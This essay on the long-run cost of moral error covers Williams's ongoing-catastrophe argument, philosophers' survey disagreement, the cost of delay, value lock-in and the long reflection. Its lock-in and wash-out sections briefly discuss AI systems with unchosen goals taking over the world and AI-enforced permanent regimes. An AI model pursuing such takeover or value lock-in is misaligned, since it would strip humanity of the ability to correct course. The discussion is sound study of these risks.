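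### Williams's argument that a catastrophe is under way

Williams does not try to identify the errors of the present. He argues that some exist, and that at least one of them probably amounts to a moral catastrophe. By this he means wrongdoing that is serious, large in scale and widely shared, so that many members of society bear some responsibility for it. His benchmark is a wrong comparable to making victims of about a million people a year. He offers two arguments, and the one from history runs as follows:

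1. People can do grave wrong while sincerely following their own and their society's moral views.
2. Almost every past society did so, through slavery, wars of conquest, religious persecution or the oppression of women.
3. Those societies were confident in their values, and we are in much the same position as they were.
4. So we probably have serious moral blind spots too.

The first premise assumes moral realism, as Williams acknowledges. The third is the easiest to dispute. A modern critic could say that free speech, mass education and the habit of looking for victims have made us better than the Romans at noticing our mistakes. Williams answers that the Romans were also proud of their progress, since they had abolished human sacrifice and the barbarians had not. He adds that the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, whereas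 his own parents grew up when many Americans took racial segregation for granted.

His other argument does not depend on history:

1. A society can go catastrophically wrong in many different ways. It can be mistaken about who has moral standing, what harms them, what it owes to the poor, whom it may punish, or what it owes to future generations.
2. On many of these questions it can err in either direction, for example by fighting too many foreign wars or too few.
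3. Even someone who is confident about each question separately should therefore doubt that they have got all of them right.

Williams supposes that a person is 95% sure of avoiding catastrophic error on each of 15 independent questions. The chance of avoiding it on all of them is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46%, which leaves a 54% chance of at least one error. He thinks this understates the risk, because a full list would be longer and many of the possible errors exclude one another. If all 15 were mutually exclusive, the chance of an error would be 75%.

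But the errors could also be correlated. A person's views on punishment, poverty and animals may all rest on the same general theory or the same trained intuitions, in which case they are likely to be all right or all wrong. In the extreme case, where a single fault would make all 15 answers wrong and nothing else could make any of them wrong, the chance of any error is still only 5%. The true figure is surely somewhere in between, so the calculation shows that doubts can accumulate but not how large the total is.

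The two arguments are evidence for different kinds of loss. The historical argument is about what whole societies did, and in many of its cases somebody at the time knew better. It therefore supports a large all-errors loss, but supports a state-of-the-art loss only where no critics existed. In the other argument, Williams asks readers to imagine that all their favourite causes have triumphed and society is organised exactly as they think best, and argues that a catastrophe would probably still be under way. This assumes away the adoption gap, at least for a well-informed reader, so the loss that remains is a state-of-the-art loss.

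An Effective Altruism Forum post that borrows Williams's title, *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, accepts his reasoning but starts from the conviction that factory farming is such a catastrophe. On that view, the catastrophe is already known, and the most urgent problem is to get people to act on an argument they have had for fifty years.

Neither of Williams's arguments shows what percentage of the future's value would be lost. A wrong done to a million people a year is terrible, but it may not affect the long-term future if a later generation stops it. Only one item on his list directly concerns the far future, namely that our choices might decide whether humanity spreads to the stars or dies out within a few centuries. He mentions this as a question with particularly high stakes.

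### What counts as the best understanding when experts disagree

All of this assumes that a best available understanding exists. In physics, one can look it up. Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, argues that philosophers have made several kinds of progress but have not converged on the truth about their big questions to the extent that mathematicians and natural scientists have. By 2014, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems David Hilbert posed in 1900 and partly solved seven more, while philosophers had not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*.

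His main evidence is the first PhilPapers survey, which in 2009 put 30 questions to philosophers at 99 leading departments. About 47% replied. Only one view, that the external world exists and we can know about it, had more than 80% support. On 23 of the 30 questions, the most popular answer had less than 60% support.

Chalmers thinks philosophers' methods explain why they don't converge more. Scientists and mathematicians can often argue from premises that nobody can reasonably deny to new and surprising conclusions. Philosophers usually need at least one premise that an opponent can reject without giving up much, so opponents mostly learn from a good argument what else they have to believe to keep their view. Disagreement becomes more sophisticated, but it rarely ends. Philosophers do agree on many smaller points, especially on what is false. *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*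 also allows that some moral questions, such as whether all people are equal, may no longer count as big questions because nearly everyone came to accept the same answer. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) repeats the complaint that philosophers have long been producing more work without converging on the big questions.

The organisers repeated the survey in 2020, so change can be measured. The most relevant question asked about theories of right action. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, deontologists by duties and rights that hold even when breaking them would do more good, and virtue ethicists by the character that acts express. The following percentages are for philosophers who chose exactly one theory.

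| | Comparable departments, 2009 | Comparable departments, 2020 | Same philosophers, 2009 | Same philosophers, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 25.9% | 22.5% | 22.8% | 20.8% |
| Consequentialism | 23.6% | 21.3% | 29.4% | 23.7% |
| Virtue ethics | 18.2% | 18.2% | 16.0% | 18.7% |
| Other answers | 32.3% | 38.0% | 31.8% | 36.8% |

No theory has a majority, and the leading one lost ground in both groups. Part of the rise in "other" is due to the 2020 form, which made it easier to endorse several theories at once. In the full 2020 sample of 1,785 philosophers, who worked at a much wider range of departments, 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism, with some people counted more than once. Moral realism rose slightly at the comparable departments, from 56% to 60%. These results show no sign of experts converging on an answer, though eleven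 years is a short time in philosophy.

Expert judgement was also somewhat unstable. Among experts who picked a side, the share who would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five ranged from 78% to 89%, depending on whether they had already answered a related question. The expert view also depends heavily on who counts as an expert. Among philosophers of religion, 78% were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers who took a side.

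Philosophers agree more about practical questions than about theories. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 82% thought abortion in the first trimester permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 75% thought capital punishment impermissible. On such questions, "the best available understanding" may have a fairly clear meaning. But when asked whether some future AI systems will be conscious, 39% said yes, 27% said no, and the rest were undecided or gave other answers, so a legislator who wanted to follow the best available understanding would not know what to do.

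Someone may have the right answer even when others disagree. Chalmers holds that one person can know something that many peers deny, although a divided community cannot collectively know it. Dellsen, Lawler and Norton, in *How Would Disagreement Undermine Progress*, similarly distinguish whether philosophers have made progress from whether anyone can tell that they have. "State of the art" could therefore mean at least three things: the best view that anybody holds, the view that a majority of experts would reach, or a compromise that gives each serious view some weight.

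The state-of-the-art loss can vary widely depending on what counts as the best understanding. Suppose experts divide evenly among three theories, one of which is true. Acting on the true theory secures 100% of the attainable value, acting on either of the others secures 70%, and a compromise secures 90%. Actual policy ignores all three and secures 75%, so the all-errors loss is 25%. If the best understanding is the best view anybody holds, the state-of-the-art loss is zero, and the whole 25% is lost because society hasn't adopted that view. If it is the compromise, the loss is 10%. If society has to pick one of the three theories at random, the expected loss is 20%.

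The compromise is probably the most useful meaning, because a society can follow it. An unknown genius with the right theory can't help people who can't tell that person from the many others who are equally confident. But a compromise needs rules for weighing conflicting views, and people disagree about those rules too. Christiano never said which meaning he had in mind. Dai asked him what he considered the state of the art on dividing money between saving, consumption and altruism, and later said he had received no answer.

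### Research, persuasion and institutions

The state-of-the-art loss is the most that better answers could save if everyone acted on them, so it is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to fund more moral philosophy. In practice, research will save less. If only a fifth of the decisions that shape the future follow the best understanding, perfecting that understanding will recover roughly a fifth of the loss until more people act on it. In Williams's example, a philosopher may know that conscious beings deserve protection, a biologist that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer how to make a net that spares them. Their knowledge can help dolphins only after someone combines it and the fishermen, or a legislature with power over them, learn of it.

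Education and persuasion can reduce the rest of the all-errors loss. Their value depends on how good the existing answers are. A campaign that persuades everyone to accept the experts' view does harm if the experts are wrong, and perhaps lasting harm if nobody is left to disagree. The case for persuasion is therefore strongest on questions such as slavery, where one answer has survived a great deal of criticism, and weak on questions such as the consciousness of future machines.

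Institutions that make it easy to change course are useful in both situations. Williams recommends laws that expire unless legislators renew them, savings that could pay for a sudden moral reform, and constitutions that let later majorities change policies. His example of what to avoid is the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 to try to prevent civil war. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked any later amendment on the subject. Clarkson's essay was 75 years old by then, and further arguments would hardly have helped. Too few states ratified the amendment, so the ordinary amendment procedure stayed open, and the country used it to abolish slavery in 1865.

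## Losses that pass and losses that last

A moral error that later generations can correct destroys very little of the long-term future's value, however terrible it is for the people who live through it. If humanity has a billion good years ahead and a mistake destroys all the value of one of them before people correct it, the future loses a billionth of its value. A mistake that nobody can ever correct and that makes every later year 1% worse destroys 1% of that value, as much as losing ten million years would.

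Slavery lasted for thousands of years, but by this measure it spoils only a few millionths of a billion-year future, unless it has permanently changed people's values or institutions. This fraction doesn't measure how bad slavery was. Because the loss rate counts only permanent losses, it can be lower in a century full of atrocities than in a comfortable one.

### The price of delay

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying space settlement. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If computers powered by one star can perform 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. If each life lasts a century, humanity loses about 10²⁹ potential lives for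 each second of delay. With ten billion biological humans around each star and no simulations, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives per second.

Despite these numbers, Bostrom argued that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. By his calculation, lowering the risk of existential catastrophe (an event that wipes out intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruins its prospects) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. According to the encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste*, most people who now use the term mean the value lost if expansion into space fails or is flawed, rather than if it is late.

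Delay also puts galaxies permanently out of reach, because space is expanding at an accelerating rate. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated that anything leaving Earth now could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies, and that about three become unreachable each year. The reachable volume shrinks by about one part in five billion a year. A delay of a million years would lose 0.02% of the galaxies, and a delay of a hundred million years about 2%. Only delays of around a billion years, which would lose 20%, make a large difference. These percentages are nearly the same for spacecraft travelling at anything from 2% to 100% of the speed of light. They depend on the standard model of cosmology, which Ord warned is not settled science.

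Bostrom considers starlight that goes unused, and Ord considers galaxies that nobody will ever reach. On either account, setting out for the stars a year later loses a billionth of the future's value or less. On Ord's figures, it would take a delay of about 50 million years to lose 1%. So if Christiano's lower guess is right, the philosophical errors of a single doubling lose as much value as a 50-million-year delay.

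Delay matters much more on a person-affecting view. Bostrom supposed that nobody alive today would live to enjoy the resources of space. Sudden extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each living person, a loss he put in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease. But if new technology might let some of today's people live long enough to benefit, more of them die first with every year of delay, and someone who holds this view has to weigh those deaths against safety.

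### Lasting moral errors among other lasting changes

Ord (2023), in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, represents the future as a curve. Its height is the value humanity produces per year, and the area under it is the total value. He asks how the area changes if someone shifts or stretches the curve slightly. The table gives his results for changes that make things worse, where *s* is a small fraction such as 1%.

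| Change | Effect on the curve | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of *d* years | Shifts right | *d* × (final yearly value − present yearly value) |
| Slow-down by a fraction *s* | Stretches to the right | *s* × (final yearly value − average yearly value) × duration |
| Fixed loss of *a* per year | Shifts down | *a* × duration |
| Diminution by a fraction *s* | Shrinks in height | *s* × average yearly value × duration |
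| Early extinction risk that lowers the chance of survival by a fraction *s* | Shrinks in expected height | *s* × average yearly value × duration |

The first two rows apply if humanity ends on a fixed date, for instance because the stars burn out. If humanity instead ends at a certain stage of technological development, a delay also postpones the end. On Ord's simplest model, such a delay is slightly good because humanity gets some extra time at its present level.

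A delay replaces a period at the final level of value with one at the present level, so the loss does not grow with the length of the future. A diminution lowers the value of every later year. A wrong answer about whose welfare counts would be a diminution if it were built permanently into a civilisation's institutions. The loss from a diminution has the same formula as the loss from a risk of extinction, so a mistake that lowers the value of every later year by 1% is as bad as one that lowers the chance of survival by 1% of its level.

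A permanent error can also be small. If people destroy a species or a great work of art, the loss lasts for ever but need not grow as civilisation grows. Ord would treat this as a fixed loss per year. In a future that produces a million times as much value per year as the present, that loss would be a tiny percentage of each year's value.

Ord objects that when someone claims to have made a lasting improvement, somebody else would probably have made it later. A scientific discovery, for example, usually only brings forward what others would have found. Similarly, an error is a passing loss if later people would have corrected it anyway. Ord thinks this objection is a serious problem for many supposed enhancements (his word for the opposite of a diminution), and that it is weakest where values become locked in.

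### Building the loss rate from its parts

Christiano gave his figure without breaking it down. A simple model, offered here only as an illustration, can show what sort of world it would describe. For a single decision, let

- *p* be the chance that it becomes irreversible during a given doubling,
- *q* be the chance that the best understanding at that time gives the wrong answer, and
- *f* be the average fraction of the future's remaining value that a wrong answer destroys.

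The expected loss from that decision in that doubling is *p* × *q* × *f*. With a 5% chance of becoming irreversible, a 50% chance of error and half the value at stake, the result is 1.25%, which is within Christiano's range. So one very important decision with a small chance of becoming irreversible soon is enough to produce his estimate. Four independent decisions of this kind would give nearly 5% per doubling. A single decision with a 50% chance of becoming irreversible would give 12.5%.

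For the all-errors loss, *q* has to be the chance that people act on a wrong answer. If that chance is 80%, the loss from the same decision is 2% rather than 1.25%.

Multiplying average values can be misleading, because societies that rush into irreversible decisions may also be the ones that reason badly. Suppose the next doubling could go in two equally likely ways. In a careful world, the decision has a 1% chance of becoming permanent and a 20% chance of being wrong. In a reckless world, these chances are 9% and 80%. The averages are still 5% and 50%, but the expected loss is 1.85%, because the decision is much more likely to become permanent in the reckless world. The relevant chance of error is therefore the one among people who have just made the decision permanent.

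The model also makes a constant loss rate look less natural than it did in Christiano's estimate, because a decision can become irreversible only once. If the chance of that is 5% in each doubling, it reaches 40% within ten doublings, and the expected loss by then is 10%. The expected loss can't exceed 25%, even if the decision is certain to become irreversible eventually. A steady loss of 1.25% per doubling removes 31% of the value in 30 doublings and eventually nearly all of it. The rate stays steady only if new decisions arise about as fast as old ones become irreversible. That may happen while new technologies keep appearing, but presumably not after people have invented nearly everything they can.

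### Postponed understanding and slower understanding

How much humanity loses by finding better answers late depends on how far those answers would reduce the loss rate. The following derivation is again an illustration, not any author's result.

Suppose that the economy keeps growing and people keep making decisions, but moral understanding stands still for *D* doublings and then advances as it would have done. The loss rate stays at its initial level for *D* extra doublings, and every later improvement arrives *D* doublings late. Over any long fixed period, humanity spends *D* more doublings at the initial rate and *D* fewer at the final rate. Therefore

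cost of postponement ≈ *D* × (initial rate − final rate).

If understanding would reduce the loss rate from 2% to 0.5% per doubling, postponing it by one doubling loses about 1.5% of the future's value. If it would eliminate the losses, the same postponement loses 2%. If the rate would stay at 2% whatever philosophers discovered, postponement adds no loss, even though humanity keeps losing value. The reasoning is the same as in Ord's formula for a delay, with loss rates in place of yearly value.

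The effect of a pause depends on what is paused. If growth and irreversible decisions stop along with philosophy, no further doublings occur, and the only loss is the tiny one from expanding into space later. If irreversible decisions wait while philosophy continues, humanity gains. A pause that reduced the loss from those decisions from 2% to 0.5% of the future's value per doubling would save 1.5% for every doubling's worth of decisions it affected, as much as humanity would lose by delaying its expansion into space by 75 million years.

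Slower progress costs more than late progress, because the gap keeps widening. Suppose the rate falls smoothly, halving every *h* doublings. Adding up all the losses leaves a share of the value equal to

exp(−initial rate × *h* / ln 2), or roughly exp(−1.44 × initial rate × *h*).

| Time for the rate to halve | Value left, starting at 1% | Value left, starting at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 doublings | 93% | 87% |
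| 10 doublings | 87% | 75% |
| 20 doublings | 75% | 56% |
| Never | almost none | almost none |

With an initial rate of 2%, slowing progress so that the rate halves every 10 doublings instead of every 5 reduces the share of value left by 12 percentage points. A one-off postponement would have to last about seven doublings to do the same damage. The table shows that doubling the speed of progress has exactly the same effect as halving the initial rate. If the rate fell in steps instead of smoothly, staying at 2% for the first ten doublings before it halved, about 67% of the value would be left rather than 75%.

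### What could become irreversible, and how soon

All these figures depend on the chance that important decisions become permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence would make it technically possible to preserve almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

Past regimes did not last because foreign powers conquered them, their leaders died, new technologies favoured new values, or their own soldiers and officials turned against them. One argument is that a regime that dominated the world and ran on AI systems would face none of these threats in the same form. It would have no foreign rivals, its officials would not age, and it would not need human soldiers, who might turn against it.

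The regime would also have to stop its values from drifting. Finnveden and his co-authors suggested it could store a detailed record of them, perhaps as a whole digital mind, and keep copies in many places so that no local disaster could destroy them all. Standard error-correction methods would keep the copies accurate. When an important question came up, the regime could start a fresh copy of the original mind, explain the situation and ask for a judgement. It could also consult many copies, each given slightly different information, and follow the majority.

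Finnveden and colleagues claim that this is feasible, not that anyone will do it. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a regime willing to give up growth and new technology would meet few surprises. They also think a trillion-year society is more likely than not to be possible, unless it meets aliens. The least certain part is whether people can give AI systems stable goals. If people can't, but keep building more powerful systems, AI systems with goals nobody chose will probably run the world, and that could be just as permanent.

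MacAskill builds on this work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He lists several choices that could shape everything afterwards:

- **Laws and treaties.** A dominant power could have an AI system enforce a constitution indefinitely. Two countries could do the same with a treaty, if each could check the other's military AI.
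- **Who is in power when ageing ends.** MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his own mind and filling the police, the army and the Politburo with copies.
- **The preferences of new beings.** If most new minds are designed, their designers can give them the moral views of the day. A dictator would have no need to watch citizens who were built never to rebel.
- **Changes to one's own mind.** A zealot could choose to become unable to doubt, and others might do something similar under social pressure.
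- **The division of space.** If star systems are easy to defend, whoever gets them first may keep them for good. An auction would favour the richest, and a rule of finders keepers would favour whoever was strongest at the time.

Some of these involve no ill will. Parents and governments that give the next generation values they sincerely believe are good could end moral progress by accident, if that progress depends on young people seeing things afresh. MacAskill also includes cases where rulers could change course at any time but never want to. To an outside observer, these look as permanent as the others.

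He expects such choices to come soon. In 2025 he cited forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus of a 77% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He thinks rapid technological change would probably follow, and that settling distant stars could begin surprisingly early, because launching small probes to every star system in the galaxy and to the other galaxies within reach might take only minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output. A group could also reach what he calls "lock-in escape velocity" by securing power for 10 years, using that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. The decisive step might then come well before anyone had the technology to make a regime permanent, and people might not recognise it at the time.

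MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value (how widely the possible outcomes are spread) will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Locking in good values also reduces the variance, so the estimate does not mean that humanity will lose a third of the future's value.

His estimate can still provide a rough value for *p*. Expected variance falls by a third if events have a one-in-three chance of settling the future's value completely and otherwise settle nothing. At recent growth rates, the rest of the century contains two to four doublings, so the chance of closure is about 10–18% per doubling. With the same illustrative 50% chance of error and 50% loss as before, the loss rate would be about 2.4–4.6%. If AI speeds up growth so much that the century contains 20 more doublings, the chance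 of closure is 2% per doubling and the loss rate about 0.5%. The expected loss over the century is around 8% in both cases.

### The case that effects wash out

Many people doubt that anything short of extinction can have predictable effects over millions of years. Empires, religions and constitutions have come and gone, and few decisions made 5,000 years ago have consequences today that anyone could have foreseen. On this view, larger forces will determine how good or bad the future is, and today's moral errors cause only temporary losses.

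The objection is stronger than it may seem, because a regime must last a very long time to matter on this scale. If a tyranny has a 1 in 100,000 chance of collapsing in any given year, it will last 100,000 years on average. That is far longer than any human institution has lasted, but only a ten-thousandth of a billion-year future. If the tyranny destroys half the value while it lasts, *f* is 0.005% rather than 50%, and the loss rate in the earlier example drops from 1.25% to about 0.0001%. For a tyranny to last for a tenth of that future, its annual chance of collapse would have to be around one in a hundred million.

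MacAskill replies that past change does not imply endless change. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always ends up in one slot. People in the past could not control the future because they died, could not choose their successors' values and could not build institutions that reliably carried out their wishes. New technology may remove all of these limits. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually.

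That argument assumes that some states have practically no exit, which the sceptic disputes. The evidence is thin on both sides. We can't learn much from history about regimes with tools that no past regime had, but nobody has shown that those tools would keep an institution's values fixed for even a century. *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, part of a series of essays arguing that this century could determine the far future, names lock-in as one of the two weakest parts of the series' case and calls the original discussion "pretty hand-wavy". Some evidence also suggests that mortality matters less than one might think. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, according to which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

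Values might also converge. If careful thought leads everyone to much the same conclusions, a society that starts with bad values but keeps thinking will correct them. Finnveden and colleagues accept that their claim would then hold only for institutions that refuse to pursue some philosophical questions. In that case, the most dangerous error would be deciding to stop pursuing such questions.

Fearing an AI takeover for its long-run effects is hard to reconcile with the view that only extinction has lasting effects. An AI system that took over the world would probably build a civilisation, so anyone with this fear must believe that some civilisations are predictably worse than others. MacAskill sees no good reason to accept that belief for AI systems and reject it for, say, different human superpowers. Other civilisations might also replace ours if humans went extinct. He thinks it more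 likely than not that another species would evolve to rebuild civilisation if most other mammals survived, and gives about even odds that aliens would otherwise settle our part of space. If these civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction might be worth about 75% less than it seems.

The chance that an error washes out is best treated as a discount on the expected loss. If that chance is 90%, the loss in the example falls from 1.25% to about 0.13% per doubling. That is well below Christiano's estimate, but it is still equivalent to a delay of about six million years. The lasting losses are negligible only if errors are nearly certain to wash out.

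### The long reflection

If delay loses little of the future's value and lasting errors lose a lot of it, humanity could stop and think before doing anything it can't undo. MacAskill and Ord have both proposed such a period, which they call the long reflection. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* gives suggested lengths ranging from centuries to millions of years. In remarks collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill shares Williams's worry about hidden moral catastrophes and concludes that we should keep our options open and put more work into finding out what is right.

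Ord's plan has three phases. Humanity first reduces the risk of existential catastrophe to a low level and keeps it there. It then reflects on what it wants, and finally acts on its conclusions. During the reflection, people would hold back from steps that might permanently set the course of the future, such as redesigning human biology, until they were confident about the broad direction, even if some questions remained unsettled.

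Waiting itself causes almost no loss on a cosmic scale. Ord argued in *The precipice* (2020) that galaxies are receding too slowly to justify haste. By his later figures, ten thousand years of reflection would put about 0.0002% of the reachable galaxies out of reach, so even a tiny improvement in what humanity does afterwards would make up for the loss.

The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, rejects the idea of a long reflection and argues that irreversible change is common. Many small choices by different people add up, within a few decades, to broad changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing nuclear war requires control over a few exceptional dangers, but preventing all such changes for centuries would require much more intrusive control, amounting to a world government. People would also grow used to a static world and might come to see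 it as ideal. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, a small group could block it, and the reflection might never end.

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker (2020) makes similar objections. In a passage that Hanson quotes, Stocker doubts that people would give up short-term gains for so long without authoritarian institutions to stop them from pursuing their own interests. He also doubts that anyone can solve moral philosophy in a vacuum, and asks why people who could keep up a shared philosophical project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

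This objection depends partly on how strictly one defines "irreversible". A society could allow changes that are hard but possible to undo, such as new cities, fashions or family structures, and forbid only a short list of steps that nobody could undo, such as sending out self-copying probes. Ord seems to have something like this in mind, since he favours keeping binding international rules to a minimum and warns that a single world state could lock in bad values. But the narrower ban is also less effective. If Hanson is right that small changes add up to shape much of the future, values could still drift a long way while the large decisions were postponed.

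The risk that the reflection never ends is harder to dismiss. If, for illustration, a long reflection had a 1% chance of becoming a permanent, stagnant order that loses half the future's value, the expected loss would be 0.5%, as much as humanity would lose by waiting 25 million years. A small yearly risk of extinction also adds up. At one in a million a year, a ten-thousand-year reflection would lose about 1% of the future's value in expectation, which is presumably why Ord wants to reduce such risks first. To be worthwhile, the reflection would have to improve the future by more than these losses, which are thousands of times larger than the value of the galaxies lost in those ten thousand years.

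People alive now would also lose out, because most of them would die long before even a few centuries of reflection ended. Longer lives might solve that problem, but abolishing ageing is one of the steps that could keep the same people in power forever.

A shorter pause on a single decision avoids many of these difficulties. Hanson says it might be possible to slow change in a few areas for a limited time to allow some thought about especially important choices. Suppose a decision would otherwise certainly become permanent in the next doubling, and waiting one more doubling would lower the chance of error from 50% to 40%. If half the future's value is at stake, waiting is worth 5% of the future's value, provided governments can enforce the pause and will agree to end it.

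## What one unresolved question can cost

Whether a decision is worth postponing depends on the value of answering the question behind it. Dai suspected that more than 10% of the future's value could be lost by leaving a single question unresolved, that of how people should divide their resources between saving, spending on themselves and their families, and altruistic causes. Christiano replied that 10% did not sound plausible.

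He gave three reasons. Philosophical understanding is only one input to the decision, alongside empirical facts and bargaining within and between people. The decision is only one of very many things that determine how well the future goes. And if people lose 10% on questions like this one, they will probably lose everything anyway, so the "less brittle" possibilities should dominate the calculation.

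Dai did not see why the other inputs mattered, since he could easily imagine changing his allocation by more than 10% because of philosophy alone. He seems right, because other inputs protect against a philosophical error only if they limit how far a person can act on it, for example when a spouse has to agree.

Another commenter then asked whether Dai meant 10% as the expected loss or only a possible one. Dai thought he could probably argue for an expected loss above 10%. To do so, he would have to describe his uncertainties and finances, list the ways his questions might be resolved, work out the loss in each case and average the results. That was a lot of work, and he was reluctant to publish such details. For now, he claimed only that the loss was at least 10% in some plausible scenarios. He also repeated that if he learned what his "true values" were, he would with high probability change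 his allocation by at least 10%.

A one in five chance of losing 10%, an expected loss of 10%, and a change in allocation are three different things. If there is otherwise no loss, the first is an expected loss of 2%. An expected loss of 10% would need something like a one in five chance of losing half. A change in allocation is an amount of money moved, and moving it may have a large or small effect on value.

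### Moving money and losing value

Suppose, for illustration, that value is the square root of the product of saving and spending. The best division is then 50-50, and someone who saves 60% and spends 40% loses only 2% of the value. If "10%" instead means a tenth of the best amount to save, so that the person saves 55%, the loss is 0.5%. To lose 10% of the value, this person would have to save about 72%.

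The loss is small because the curve is nearly flat around its highest point, where a little more saving almost makes up for a little less spending. The curve has no flat region if only saving counts. Suppose people need 40% of their income to live on and any spending beyond that has no value. They should save 60%, and if they save only 50%, they lose 17% of the possible value. So Dai's restated claim is compatible with a loss of either 0.5% or 17%, depending on how well one use of money can substitute for another.

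The commenter offered an argument that Christiano might have had in mind, but warned that it might be confused. In it, someone starts with a 50-50 split between spending and saving and knows that a number of considerations will each shift the ratio by a factor of two in one direction or the other. With many considerations, the final split will probably be close to all saving or all spending, so skipping one may not change the value much.

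The commenter calculated that ten considerations would shift the ratio by a factor of √10 × 2, or about 6. But the shifts multiply, so the net number of doublings or halvings grows with the square root of the number of considerations. Ten independent shifts typically change the ratio by a factor of about 2^√10, or 9, which gives a split of roughly 90-10. There is, however, a 25% chance that the shifts cancel exactly and leave the person at 50-50, and a 34% chance that the ratio reaches 16:1 or more.

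The correction strengthens the argument a little, since it puts the typical division nearer the extremes. Whether skipping a consideration then loses less value depends on how value responds to the division. One way to extend the square-root example is to let value be s^a × c^(1−a), where s is the share saved, c the share spent and a the share that it would be right to save. A person who saves half and misses a consideration in favour of saving should have saved two-thirds, and loses 5.5% of the value that the right division would have given. A person who saves 90% and misses one consideration loses 1.5% if it favoured saving and 3% if it favoured spending. This supports the commenter's point, at least for this way of measuring value. But someone who ignores all ten considerations and saves half, when it would be right to save 90%, loses 31%.

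### Saving and control of the universe

Dai's main argument for a large loss was that, on one plausible view, the future's value depends heavily on how much of the universe belongs to people or AI systems that will eventually put it to the best use. That share depends on how much they save compared with people and AI systems that have the wrong values.

The effect of a small difference in saving grows with time. Suppose two groups each own half of all wealth and earn 5% a year on it. The group with good values reinvests 50% of its earnings and the other reinvests 60%, so their wealth grows by 2.5% and 3% a year. The first group's share falls to 38% after one century, 27% after two and 8% after five. If the universe is then divided in proportion to wealth, and the other group's part is worth nothing, the world loses 84% of the value it would have had with equal shares.

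Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) supports the economic part of this argument. They argue that full automation will probably make inequality grow without end, until the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated of today's AI investors control all the galaxies, and they see no obvious solution. They cite the economist Thomas Piketty's observation that the capital of the rich grows faster partly because they save more, but mainly because they earn higher returns, since managing a large fortune well costs less relative to its size. A person with excellent values but modest savings would therefore fall behind even with the right philosophy of saving.

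The argument also depends on the other group's values being bad. If its part of the universe is worth 80% as much as the first group's, the loss is 9% after five centuries and can never exceed 11%. Taxes, wars or a treaty that divides space by population could break the link between wealth and control. The loss also comes only from differences in saving, so if everyone saved too little for the same mistaken reason, the shares would not change.

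Even so, Dai has shown how a single question could matter far more than Christiano's second reason allows. The number of other factors doesn't limit its importance if it determines who settles them. But he has not shown that the people with the best values are likely to save too little *because* they lack philosophical understanding. Some of them may know that patient investors gain influence and still prefer to spend, in which case better philosophy would not help.

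### The value of an answer

Decision theory has a standard way to do the averaging that Dai described. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, apply it to moral questions. The value of moral information is W − I, where W is the expected value of choosing after learning the answer and I is the expected value of the best choice made without it. Leaving the question open therefore loses a fraction (W − I)/W of the value people could have expected with the answer.

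Their main example is a foundation with $10 million to give away. It can buy mosquito nets, which provide one extra year of healthy human life per $100, or fund campaigns that spare 3,800 hens a year in a cage per $100. Its leader is 99% sure that sparing hens has no value, and gives a 1% chance to the view that sparing one hen that year is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. Spending the full $10 million on nets would provide 100,000 healthy years. Spending it on the hen campaigns would be worth 3.8 million if hens do matter that much, but 38,000 in expectation, so she should buy nets.

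If she could learn the truth first, there is a 1% chance that she would switch and gain the equivalent of 3.7 million years. The information is therefore worth 37,000 years in expectation, or $3.7 million. She can expect 137,000 years with the answer and 100,000 without it, so she loses 27% of the expected value by leaving this one question unresolved. However, the credences are invented, and the question concerns one grant, not the whole future.

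The same method works for population ethics, the study of how to value acts that affect who will exist. Suppose a society has to choose between spending, saving and a compromise. It is 70% confident that only the welfare of people alive now matters, and 30% confident in the total view, which counts future people's welfare equally. The numbers below are invented, and extinction is assigned a value of zero.

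| Choice | Value if only present people count | Value on the total view | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Save | 40 | 200 | 88 |
| Compromise | 80 | 180 | 110 |

If the society doesn't know the answer, it should compromise, for an expected value of 110. If it could first learn the answer, it would spend in the first case and save in the second, for an expected value of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 200 = 130. Learning the answer would therefore add 20, and leaving the question open loses 20/130, or about 15%, of the value the society could expect if it knew the answer. Without the option to compromise, its best choice would be to spend, and the loss would rise to 23%, so a good compromise partly substitutes for knowing the answer.

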